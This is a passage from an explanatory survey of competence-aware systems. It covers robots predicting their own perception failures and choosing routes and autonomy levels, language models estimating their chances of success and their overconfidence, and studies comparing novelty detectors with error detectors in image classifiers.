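A robot can also check its estimates against its own later ones. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) applied this to a program that tracks a robot's position from camera images. Later images usually improve the estimate of where the robot was a moment ago, so the difference between the early and late estimates is a sample of the early error. Rabiee and Biswas also checked the later estimates against a laser scanner. A network trained on these error samples predicted which image features would be unreliable, and the tracking program gave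 those features less weight. On a real robot, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres.

One of the error sources the network found was the robot's own shadow, a very familiar sight for a robot. Rabiee and Biswas point out that novelty detectors don't capture errors caused by noise or missing information.

In a simulated comparison, the error predictor's F1 score for detecting depth errors fell from 0.687 in a familiar city to 0.652 in a new neighbourhood. An ensemble of three depth networks scored 0.720 in both places, although the error predictor gave probabilities that matched the errors better and needed less computation. The ensemble's score depended on tuning with recorded errors, and without it the F1 was 0.616 in the city and 0.488 in the neighbourhood.

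### From predicted errors to a different route

A vision error does not always make a trip fail, since a phantom obstacle beside the path may have no effect. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich et al., 2021) therefore adds another model that predicts whether the robot will fail from the image patches likely to cause vision errors. Its labels come from a human operator who intervened when the robot failed, so this stage does need some human input.

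The planner works on a map of places joined by edges, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. It treats the trip as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Driving along an edge leads to the next place if the robot succeeds and to a failure state if it does not. Leaving a failure state has a recovery cost. The planner finds the actions that minimise the expected remaining cost V from each state s:

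V(s) = min_a [ C(s, a) + Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, taking the predicted failures into account.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The first takes 100 seconds and crosses a lobby that the robot has driven through hundreds of times, but its cameras often misread the polished floor, and it fails on 15% of trips. The second takes 130 seconds along a newly opened corridor with a plain carpet, where it fails on 2%. A failure adds 400 seconds, after which the robot completes the trip. The expected costs in seconds are

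lobby: 100 + 0.15 × 400 = 160
new corridor: 130 + 0.02 × 400 = 138

The robot should take the new corridor. A planner that considered only travel time, or one that avoided unfamiliar places, would choose the lobby. The lobby would be better if recovery took less than about 231 seconds, or if the failure rate in the new corridor were above 7.5%.

The robot has to learn these probabilities. Rabiee and colleagues start every edge at the same small probability of failure and update it in log-odds form:

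l_t = log( p / (1 − p) ) + l_{t−1} − l_0

where p is the failure probability predicted from the latest observation, l_{t−1} is the previous log-odds and l_0 is the starting value. If both routes start at 1%, their expected costs are 104 and 134, so the robot heads for the lobby. When its cameras pick up the polished floor and the model predicts a 15% chance of failure, the estimate for the lobby becomes 15% and the robot replans. It has to see the hazard first, but it does not have to fail there.

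A second prediction of 15% would raise the estimate to about 76%, because the formula treats each observation as independent evidence. This is reasonable for a hazard that is either present or absent, if the observations are independent, but wrong for a floor that causes a failure on 15% of trips, where the estimate should stay at 15%.

Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts past failures on each edge, in environments that were new to both.

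| Test | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |
| Real robot, indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |

In the simulation, the reported rates imply that the robot with failure prediction experienced 3 of 78 avoidable failures, compared with 17 for the robot that counted failures. Its trips took about as long as those of a planner given the true failure probabilities, on tasks that both completed. The counting planner has to fail on an edge before it can learn to avoid it, so it is at a disadvantage in any new environment. The experiment did not include a planner that avoided unfamiliar-looking places, so it does not directly compare failure prediction with novelty detection.

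The model correctly identified both severe and recoverable failures more than 70% of the time. Most of its mistakes involved hazards that looked very different from those in its training data. A classifier that predicted failure directly from whole images did about as well in the training environment but much worse in a new one, so using only patches likely to cause vision errors helped the model generalise.

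### Planning around hazards at close range

Other planners use competence estimates to choose the robot's next few movements. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a planner that samples possible paths and rejects those near parts of the image where the vision model is likely to be wrong. If no path remains, the robot backs up slightly and turns away.

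Rejecting paths outright can leave a robot with no usable path. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) presents a robot that learns hazards from experience, including surfaces that make it misjudge its own motion. The robot gives hazards a graded penalty instead of a fixed boundary, which let it stop, reverse or reroute in tests where versions with fixed boundaries tended to keep going. In a corridor 2.5 metres wide, a competing method drew avoidance zones with a radius of 0.75 to 2.5 metres, making it impassable for a robot 0.4 metres wide.

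Planning ahead will not prevent every failure, so robots also need a way to recover. *InFeR* (2025) describes a navigation system that tries to recover from a failure and asks a human to take over if it cannot. When a pedestrian blocked the robot's path, it backed up and then turned away. A robot using this system completed a 300-metre route from an indoor plaza through a park despite critical failures.

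### Choosing the action and the level of autonomy together

A competence-aware system plans both what to do and how much human help to use. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduced the idea, and *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) developed the theory. The 2022 paper's main example is a self-driving car with four levels of autonomy.

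| Level | What the human does | Feedback the car can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Drives | None |
| 1: verified | Approves or refuses each manoeuvre beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| 2: supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or none |
| 3: unsupervised | Need not watch | Override or none |

Level 0 is full deferral. At the other levels, the car learns how likely each kind of feedback is for a given situation and action, and the planner uses these probabilities to predict what will happen. At level 2, for example,

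P(next state) = P(no override) × P(next state if the car acts) + P(override) × P(next state if the human acts)

At level 1, a refusal leaves the car where it is. The planner then chooses an action and a level together to minimise a weighted sum of the cost of the trip, the cost of operating at that level and the burden on the human.

In the delivery example, suppose that a human can supervise the robot, that each second of supervision adds half a second to the cost, and that supervision reduces the failure rate to 1% on either route.

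| Plan | Travel | Supervision | Expected recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, unsupervised | 100 | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| Lobby, supervised | 100 | 50 | 4 | 154 |
| New corridor, unsupervised | 130 | 0 | 8 | 138 |
| New corridor, supervised | 130 | 65 | 4 | 199 |

The best plan is still to take the new corridor alone. If that corridor is closed, the robot should ask for supervision before it enters the lobby. A trigger based only on the lobby would make the robot ask for help on a trip that did not need any.

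Basich and colleagues define competence as the best level of autonomy for an action, not as a probability of success:

χ(s, a) = argmin_{l ∈ L} q*(s, (a, l); λ_H)

Here L is the set of levels, and λ_H gives the human's true feedback probabilities. The function q* is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l in situation s and then acting optimally. In the example, the robot's competence is level 2 for the lobby and level 3 for the new corridor.

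The car starts with a set of permitted levels for each situation and must ask the human before trying a neighbouring level outside that set. Basich and colleagues prove that, as feedback accumulates, the system converges to the best level in every situation. The proof assumes that:

- the human's feedback follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation, action and level;
- the system keeps receiving feedback on every combination of situation and action;
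- the system can reach the best level through a series of levels that the human permits;
- the system stops exploring once more feedback would hardly improve its choices.

These conditions are hard to meet. People may become more trusting as they get used to a car, which changes their feedback. A planner that avoids a difficult junction also stops collecting feedback about it, as happened with the tired radiologist.

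Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulation on a road map of Amherst, Massachusetts. The simulated humans gave correct feedback 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, or started at 60% and improved. In every case the car reached the best level in all the situations it could encounter, though it needed about twice as much feedback with the 80% human. On one route, after fewer than 40 feedback signals, it clearly outperformed a car that always drove under supervision. It also learned to avoid areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads, such as the town centre.

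### What the human permits and what the robot can do

Such a system largely learns what the human will allow, which may differ from what the robot can do. It learns the human's feedback probabilities, but its model of the robot's own actions is fixed in advance, and Basich and colleagues assume that this model is accurate wherever the human permits autonomy. They acknowledge that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be".

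A supervisor who trusts the robot too much can make it unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot's built-in model wrongly gives the lobby a failure rate of 2%, and the supervisor never intervenes. The planner then calculates a cost of 108 for crossing the lobby alone and keeps choosing it over the new corridor at 138, although the true cost is 160. More feedback from the same supervisor will not correct the mistake. In a real case of a human wrongly giving permission, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

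Too little trust leads to needless deferral. One simulated passenger took over when other cars were waiting behind, even if it was safe for the car to stay put. The car's model did not include the traffic behind it, so this feedback seemed random, and the car learned to hand over control in many situations it could have handled. Basich and colleagues added a method for finding features that explain the feedback. With this method, after fewer than 50 feedback signals, the car reached the best level in all or nearly all the situations it visited, although the best level still took the passenger's impatience into account.

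Real drivers also differ from one another. Basich and colleagues used eleven features from a prototype car's model to analyse when two safety drivers overrode the car. One feature's correlation with a certain type of override was 0.26 for one driver and −0.15 for the other. A feedback model learned from one person may therefore work poorly for another.

Permission can still reflect a human's knowledge that the robot lacks, such as of black ice that the sensors cannot detect or a law against autonomous driving in a school zone. Learning from permission is therefore useful, but the planner needs a separate estimate of what the robot can do. The failure predictions of Rabiee and colleagues could supply one if engineers used them in place of the fixed model of the robot's actions. With an accurate prediction of 15% for the lobby, the planner would calculate a cost of 160 instead of 108 and choose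 the new corridor, even if the supervisor never intervened.

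## Language models judging their own ability

Developers can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed at a task, which they can't do with a robot's control program. The model's answer, or an internal signal with the same meaning, is a self-estimate. If self-estimates are accurate, developers can use them to trigger deferral without building a separate competence model.

### Four self-estimates

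The self-estimate that usually takes the least compute is a probability of success that the model states before trying the task. The developer describes the task and asks for a number from 0 to 100, which the model can give in a single short reply. The agent can then defer before it has used many resources or done any damage.

A model can draw on more information if it states its confidence after attempting the task. The same model, often in a fresh session, reviews the result and estimates the probability that it is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a review at $0.23 per coding task, or $0.52 when the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs. Those figures exclude the cost of the attempt, and the estimate comes too late if the agent has already done something it can't undo.

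A developer can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it, by measuring how often repeated samples agree. The developer asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies, and counts how often the most common answer appears. If 16 of 20 replies name the same city, the agreement is 80%. Twenty samples take about twenty times as much compute as one. The developer also has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy for city names and hard for two long changes to a program. Agreement will be 100% if the model makes the same mistake every time, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

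The fourth self-estimate comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the activations and a set of questions the model has already answered, with each answer marked right or wrong.

### P(IK)

An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), tested models' estimates of their own correctness, made before and after answering. For the estimates made after answering, the researchers showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% whether or not the answer was right. Worked examples improved calibration more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of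 its sampled answers before it judged one of them helped on short questions, but less on code and mathematical word problems.

The estimate before answering is called P(IK), the probability that "I know". To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set. They gave the model an extra output p and trained the whole model to predict the labels. The loss for this question is

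−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when 20/p = 10/(1 − p), or p = 2/3. The model therefore learns to estimate, in a single pass, the share of its answers that would be right. This share can be high without any knowledge. When asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, ranked new trivia questions well. The table shows its AUROC on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

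| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model's ability to rank questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly carried over to new tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its estimates on them had a Brier score of 0.194. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always estimating 50% gives 0.25. Training on all four tasks reduced the arithmetic score to 0.042.

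P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. The model gave itself an 18% chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and a 78% chance when an encyclopedia article containing the answer preceded the question. A low P(IK) could therefore indicate missing information, though this result doesn't show whether agents would then ask for it.

P(IK) may mostly measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46%, compared with 41% on questions that only model B answered correctly. B's average was 48% on the questions only B answered correctly and 41% on those only A did. The estimates therefore reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but not much. In another test, they trained each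 model to predict the other's results. B predicted A's successes as well as A did (both had an AUROC of 0.863), while A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's (0.846 against 0.872).

### Familiar names and missing facts

Whether a question mentions a familiar name is one clue to how hard it will be. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They called a player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong.

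One component was active almost exclusively on known names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown ones, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these components while asking the model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller model refuse nearly every question, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals slightly. The "unknown" component also reduced later layers' attention to the name, so it may interfere with recalling facts as well as with deciding whether to answer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model.

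Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the model's internal features promote an "I can't answer" response and appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball", but it declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name.

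The mechanism failed when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name a paper. The researchers tested this account of the mechanism by changing the features directly.

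| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| Paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | The model eventually refuses |
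| Paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | The model invents an answer |

Most of these results support the explanation, but the third does not, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also chose cases where their method worked, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

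The familiarity features work much like a novelty detector for names and have the same limitation, since a model can recognise Karpathy's name without being able to recall a paper by him. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for a signal that predicts errors on the questions a model did answer. The best component they found in another small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on text about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

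People make a similar mistake. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, concluded that an early feeling of knowing depends on how familiar the question's terms are, and is not just an early retrieval of the answer. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe made half of the cues more familiar by having people rate them for pleasantness before learning them in pairs with other items. The familiar cues raised people's feeling of knowing the missing partner but did not improve their recall. Generating the partners instead of reading them improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. In another experiment, however, which used general-knowledge questions, exposure to the answer also raised the feeling of knowing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the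 Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing first, and that the information people can bring to mind affects it later if the question is familiar enough.

### Predicting answers to single questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared stated confidence with a probe and with an outside predictor on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe reads the activations h after the model has processed the question but before it has written anything. If μ_right is the average activation for questions the model answered correctly and μ_wrong the average for the others, then

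w = μ_right − μ_wrong
score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the activations lie nearer to the average for correct answers. About 160 labelled questions were enough for robust performance.

The outside predictor had no access to the model. It learned from the model's record of right and wrong answers, using a numerical summary of each question's text produced by a different model. The predictor and the probe were both trained only on trivia. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

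| Test questions | Stated confidence | Probe | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The outside predictor was slightly better on the kind of question it was trained on, but the probe was better on most of the others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations contain information about the model's ability that the question's text does not. This is plausible, but the probe's simpler classifier may also have helped it generalise.

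Stated confidence was weak on average. The one exception was the 70-billion-parameter model on simple arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, better than its probe's 0.835. No method worked well on word problems, possibly because success there depends on reasoning that the model has not yet done when the probe reads its activations. The training data may also matter, since P(IK) improved on word problems after training on more than trivia.

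The probe may partly measure familiarity. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was a birth year for the writer A. A. Milne that was off by ten years, and the highest-scoring correct answers included those for Darwin and Einstein.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short Python tasks. All of the models overestimated their success rates, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking, and only the Claude models showed a trend towards both. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) likewise found that models were generally poor at predicting properties of their own answers, including whether a question would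 be hard for them, and that larger models were not consistently better.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge a longer task better once they have started it. They gave ten models 499 real software problems and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. Only four models ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting an answer than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

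Kaddour and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 harder software problems. In each case, another copy of the model made the estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
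| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates made before the attempt ranked the problems slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewer could see the finished work. With only 100 problems, the differences are not statistically significant, but they are in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is. In one case, the model estimated 45% before the attempt because it had identified a detail it might get wrong. After seeing the solution, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

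Estimates during the attempt were not much better. Opus's average estimate fell from 58% when the attempt was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done, and it fell slightly more on problems the agent went on to solve. A trigger that handed over control when confidence dropped would not have distinguished failures from successes.

### Overconfidence and poor ranking

Opus's estimates were 10 percentage points too high on average halfway through the attempts, and 10 points too low three quarters of the way through. The average was probably about right somewhere in between, but the AUROC was 0.52 both times, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Correcting average overconfidence therefore doesn't make a self-estimate useful for choosing which tasks to defer.

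Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of success on tasks it solves 90% of the time and an 85% chance on tasks it solves 30% of the time. It is overconfident, but a threshold of 90% separates the two groups. If another model estimates 90% for every task, no threshold can separate the tasks it usually solves from those it usually fails.

Recalibration has the same limit. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's reviews, the average gap between estimates and success rates fell from 42 percentage points to 1. If the fitted curve rises steadily, it preserves the order of the estimates, so the AUROC remains 0.58. With such a weak ranking, most of the corrected estimates will probably lie fairly close to the average success rate of 35%. In the thousand-task example, where the agent should act only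 if it has at least a 93% chance of success, it would defer nearly everything, which is the right decision given the information but makes the agent almost useless.

Moving the threshold can help when the ranking is better than chance. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share a of the contracts it can fulfil and a share b of the others, its expected profit per contract is

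½ × (a − b)

Accepting everything gives a profit of zero, and so does any threshold applied to a random ranking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first. By the fifth contract, after seeing its earlier results, it accepted about half, and its profit rose although its ranking did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from the estimates.

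Both problems affect the Brier score. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on 100 tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from all its estimates lowers its Brier score by the square of that average. For GLM-5.2, this gives 0.21 − 0.13² = 0.19. The last column shows the highest possible score for a forecaster who always gives the model's average success rate.

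| Model | Success rate | Average overconfidence | Brier score | After subtraction | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

After the correction, the estimates are about as accurate as the constant forecast, which gives every task the same probability of success. A more flexible correction might make them more accurate. On one task from a harder set, Qwen and GLM each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

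A correction can carry over to new tasks. On the harder set, all three models were only 2 to 3 points more overconfident, so a correction fitted to the first set would still have removed most of the error. But the error can also change in size and direction. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) trained on trivia was far too low for story completion. Developers therefore need some results from the new tasks to check the correction, just as they do to set a novelty detector's threshold.

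### Training the estimate, and using an outside judge

A developer with such a record can also use it to train the model's stated confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small Qwen model that carried out household tasks, played text games and shopped on a simulated website. At each step the model chose an action and stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was

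1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest when c = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

On recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 for household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 for text games and from 0.46 to 0.85 for shopping. But an outside predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better in two of the three settings, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two quantities could explain, the remainder still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

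Hathidara also distinguished between recognising a hard task and recognising that an attempt is going wrong. When the agent trained by acting in the household setting, it learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task. Such an estimate could help decide which tasks to give to a human but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

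Another model can be a better judge than the agent itself. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen and GLM separately choose the most promising of Qwen's 32 attempts at each task. Random choices succeeded 42.0% of the time, Qwen's choices 54.2% and GLM's 64.6%, while a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. On one task from the harder set, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded.

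An outside judge may not be independent, however, so treating agreement between models as confirmation can badly mislead a developer. Before the attempts, the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the prompt told the models to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on 44% of the problems, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

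An outside predictor trained on the agent's record does not rely on another model's judgment, but it needs new data when the agent changes. Internal signals can also need new data after such a change. Before Hathidara's training, the model's uncertainty about its next word predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. After training, that uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.40 for text games and 0.43 for shopping, so the model tended to be more certain of its words on failed attempts.

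## Do novelty detectors catch errors? Comparisons on classifiers

A language model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Image classifiers allow a more systematic test of this gap between familiarity and accuracy, because researchers can check every answer against a label. Several groups have tested how well the same detectors flag foreign inputs and how well they flag wrong answers. The detectors that do best on one task often do worse on the other.

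### Errors that a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) with nine unfamiliar (OOD) datasets, 27 in total. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained covariate shifts (brightening, blurring and pixelation), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They ran all the tests on two network architectures.

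They first simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known source of each image. On the new-class sets, its median recall for the classifier's errors was below 0.93, and recall was lower still under covariate shift and attacks. All the errors it missed were on ordinary images. Its precision was 1 on new classes, where the classifier can't be right, but under covariate shift and attacks it also rejected many correct answers.

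These figures depend on which inputs count as novel, and that choice was arbitrary in the brightness example from the first section. Accuracy there was 0.937 on the original pictures and 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. If a test mixes equal numbers of original and brightened pictures, and a perfect detector rejects all the brightened ones, these accuracies imply the following results.

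| Brightness factor | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected pictures that the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% |

Guérin and colleagues used a factor of 3 in their experiments. At that level the classifier was still right more than half the time, so most of the rejections were unnecessary.

They also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the detectors were judged on errors or on OOD inputs. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, so a developer who wanted to miss as few errors as possible but relied on OOD results might have passed it over. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised its average recall for errors from 0.75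 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

### FD-Shifts

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that puts methods from several separate fields through the same test. The researchers trained classifiers on six image collections, including tissue slides and pictures from wildlife cameras. They tested them on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subgroups of known classes (such as a breed of ape absent from training) and new classes. They scored the methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, reported here as an average error rate.

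No method they tested beat the softmax baselines across this range. The table compares maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance, both on vision transformers. Lower values are better.

| Training images | Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar subgroups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
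| CIFAR-100 | New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Wildlife cameras | Ordinary | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife cameras | Unfamiliar subgroups | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Wildlife cameras | New classes | 26.7% | 36.0% |

New classes were a partial exception to the general result. The distance did better on some new classes and worse on others, including those from the wildlife cameras.

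ConfidNet, the early failure predictor, did not beat maximum softmax probability overall either. With a convolutional network (an older design) on ordinary wildlife pictures, its average error rate was 14.3%, against 6.2% for that baseline, though it did better than the baseline on tissue slides.

The baseline may also have been underestimated in earlier studies because of rounding. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so very confident predictions can all round to exactly 1 and can then no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

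### Rulers on skin photographs

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested a more realistic form of covariate shift. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes include a ruler, and breast ultrasound images sometimes carry annotations, neither of which helps with the diagnosis. The researchers trained networks only on images without these artefacts, then tested 16 detectors on 478 images with them and on held-out ordinary images. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors on each target.

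| Images and network | Softmax, finding artefacts | Distance, finding artefacts | Softmax, finding wrong diagnoses | Distance, finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis distance was far better at finding the artefacts but worse at finding wrong diagnoses, though only slightly worse with ResNet18 on skin images. Neither score was good at finding wrong diagnoses. When Anthony and Kamnitsas used the distance to reject images, the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate than with no filter.

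They also made a copy of each image with the artefact edited out, and found that some diagnoses were right only when the artefact was present, which counting errors does not reveal. Among images with artefacts, filtering by softmax confidence raised the share of such diagnoses, so part of its apparent success came from answers that were right for the wrong reason. These answers would probably become errors at a clinic where rulers appeared beside different kinds of lesion.

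### Why each score does better on one target

An invented classifier with two features shows the mechanism. The first feature, z₁, separates cats, centred at −2, from dogs, centred at 2. The second responds to rulers, is centred at 0 for both classes and does not affect the label. Each feature has a variance of 1 within a class, and cats and dogs are equally common. The probability of "dog" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−4z₁)), and the Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance to the nearer centre. A threshold of about 6 would pass 95% of ordinary images.

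| Image | Features | Top probability | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat or dog | (0.2, 0) | 69% | 3.2 | Wrong 31% of the time |
| Dog beside a ruler | (2, 5) | over 99.9% | 25 | Right |
| Fox beside a ruler | (2, 5) | over 99.9% | 25 | Wrong |

The softmax score flags the blurred image, which is between the two classes, but not the images with rulers, because the ruler doesn't change the label. The distance score accepts the blurred image and rejects both images with rulers. This is correct if the task is to find rulers, but if the task is to find errors, it is correct only for the fox. The dog and the fox have identical features, so no score computed from those features can separate them. Whether rejecting distant images is worthwhile depends on how many of them are foxes.

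Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that maximum softmax probability is a single number, so at any given input, small changes affect it along only one direction in feature space. In a transformer with 768 features, small changes in the other 767 directions don't affect the score. A feature distance includes all 768 directions, which helps it detect foreign content. But Shin and Kim also found that most of what feature distances reveal about errors is how well the classes separate, and the softmax score already contains that information.

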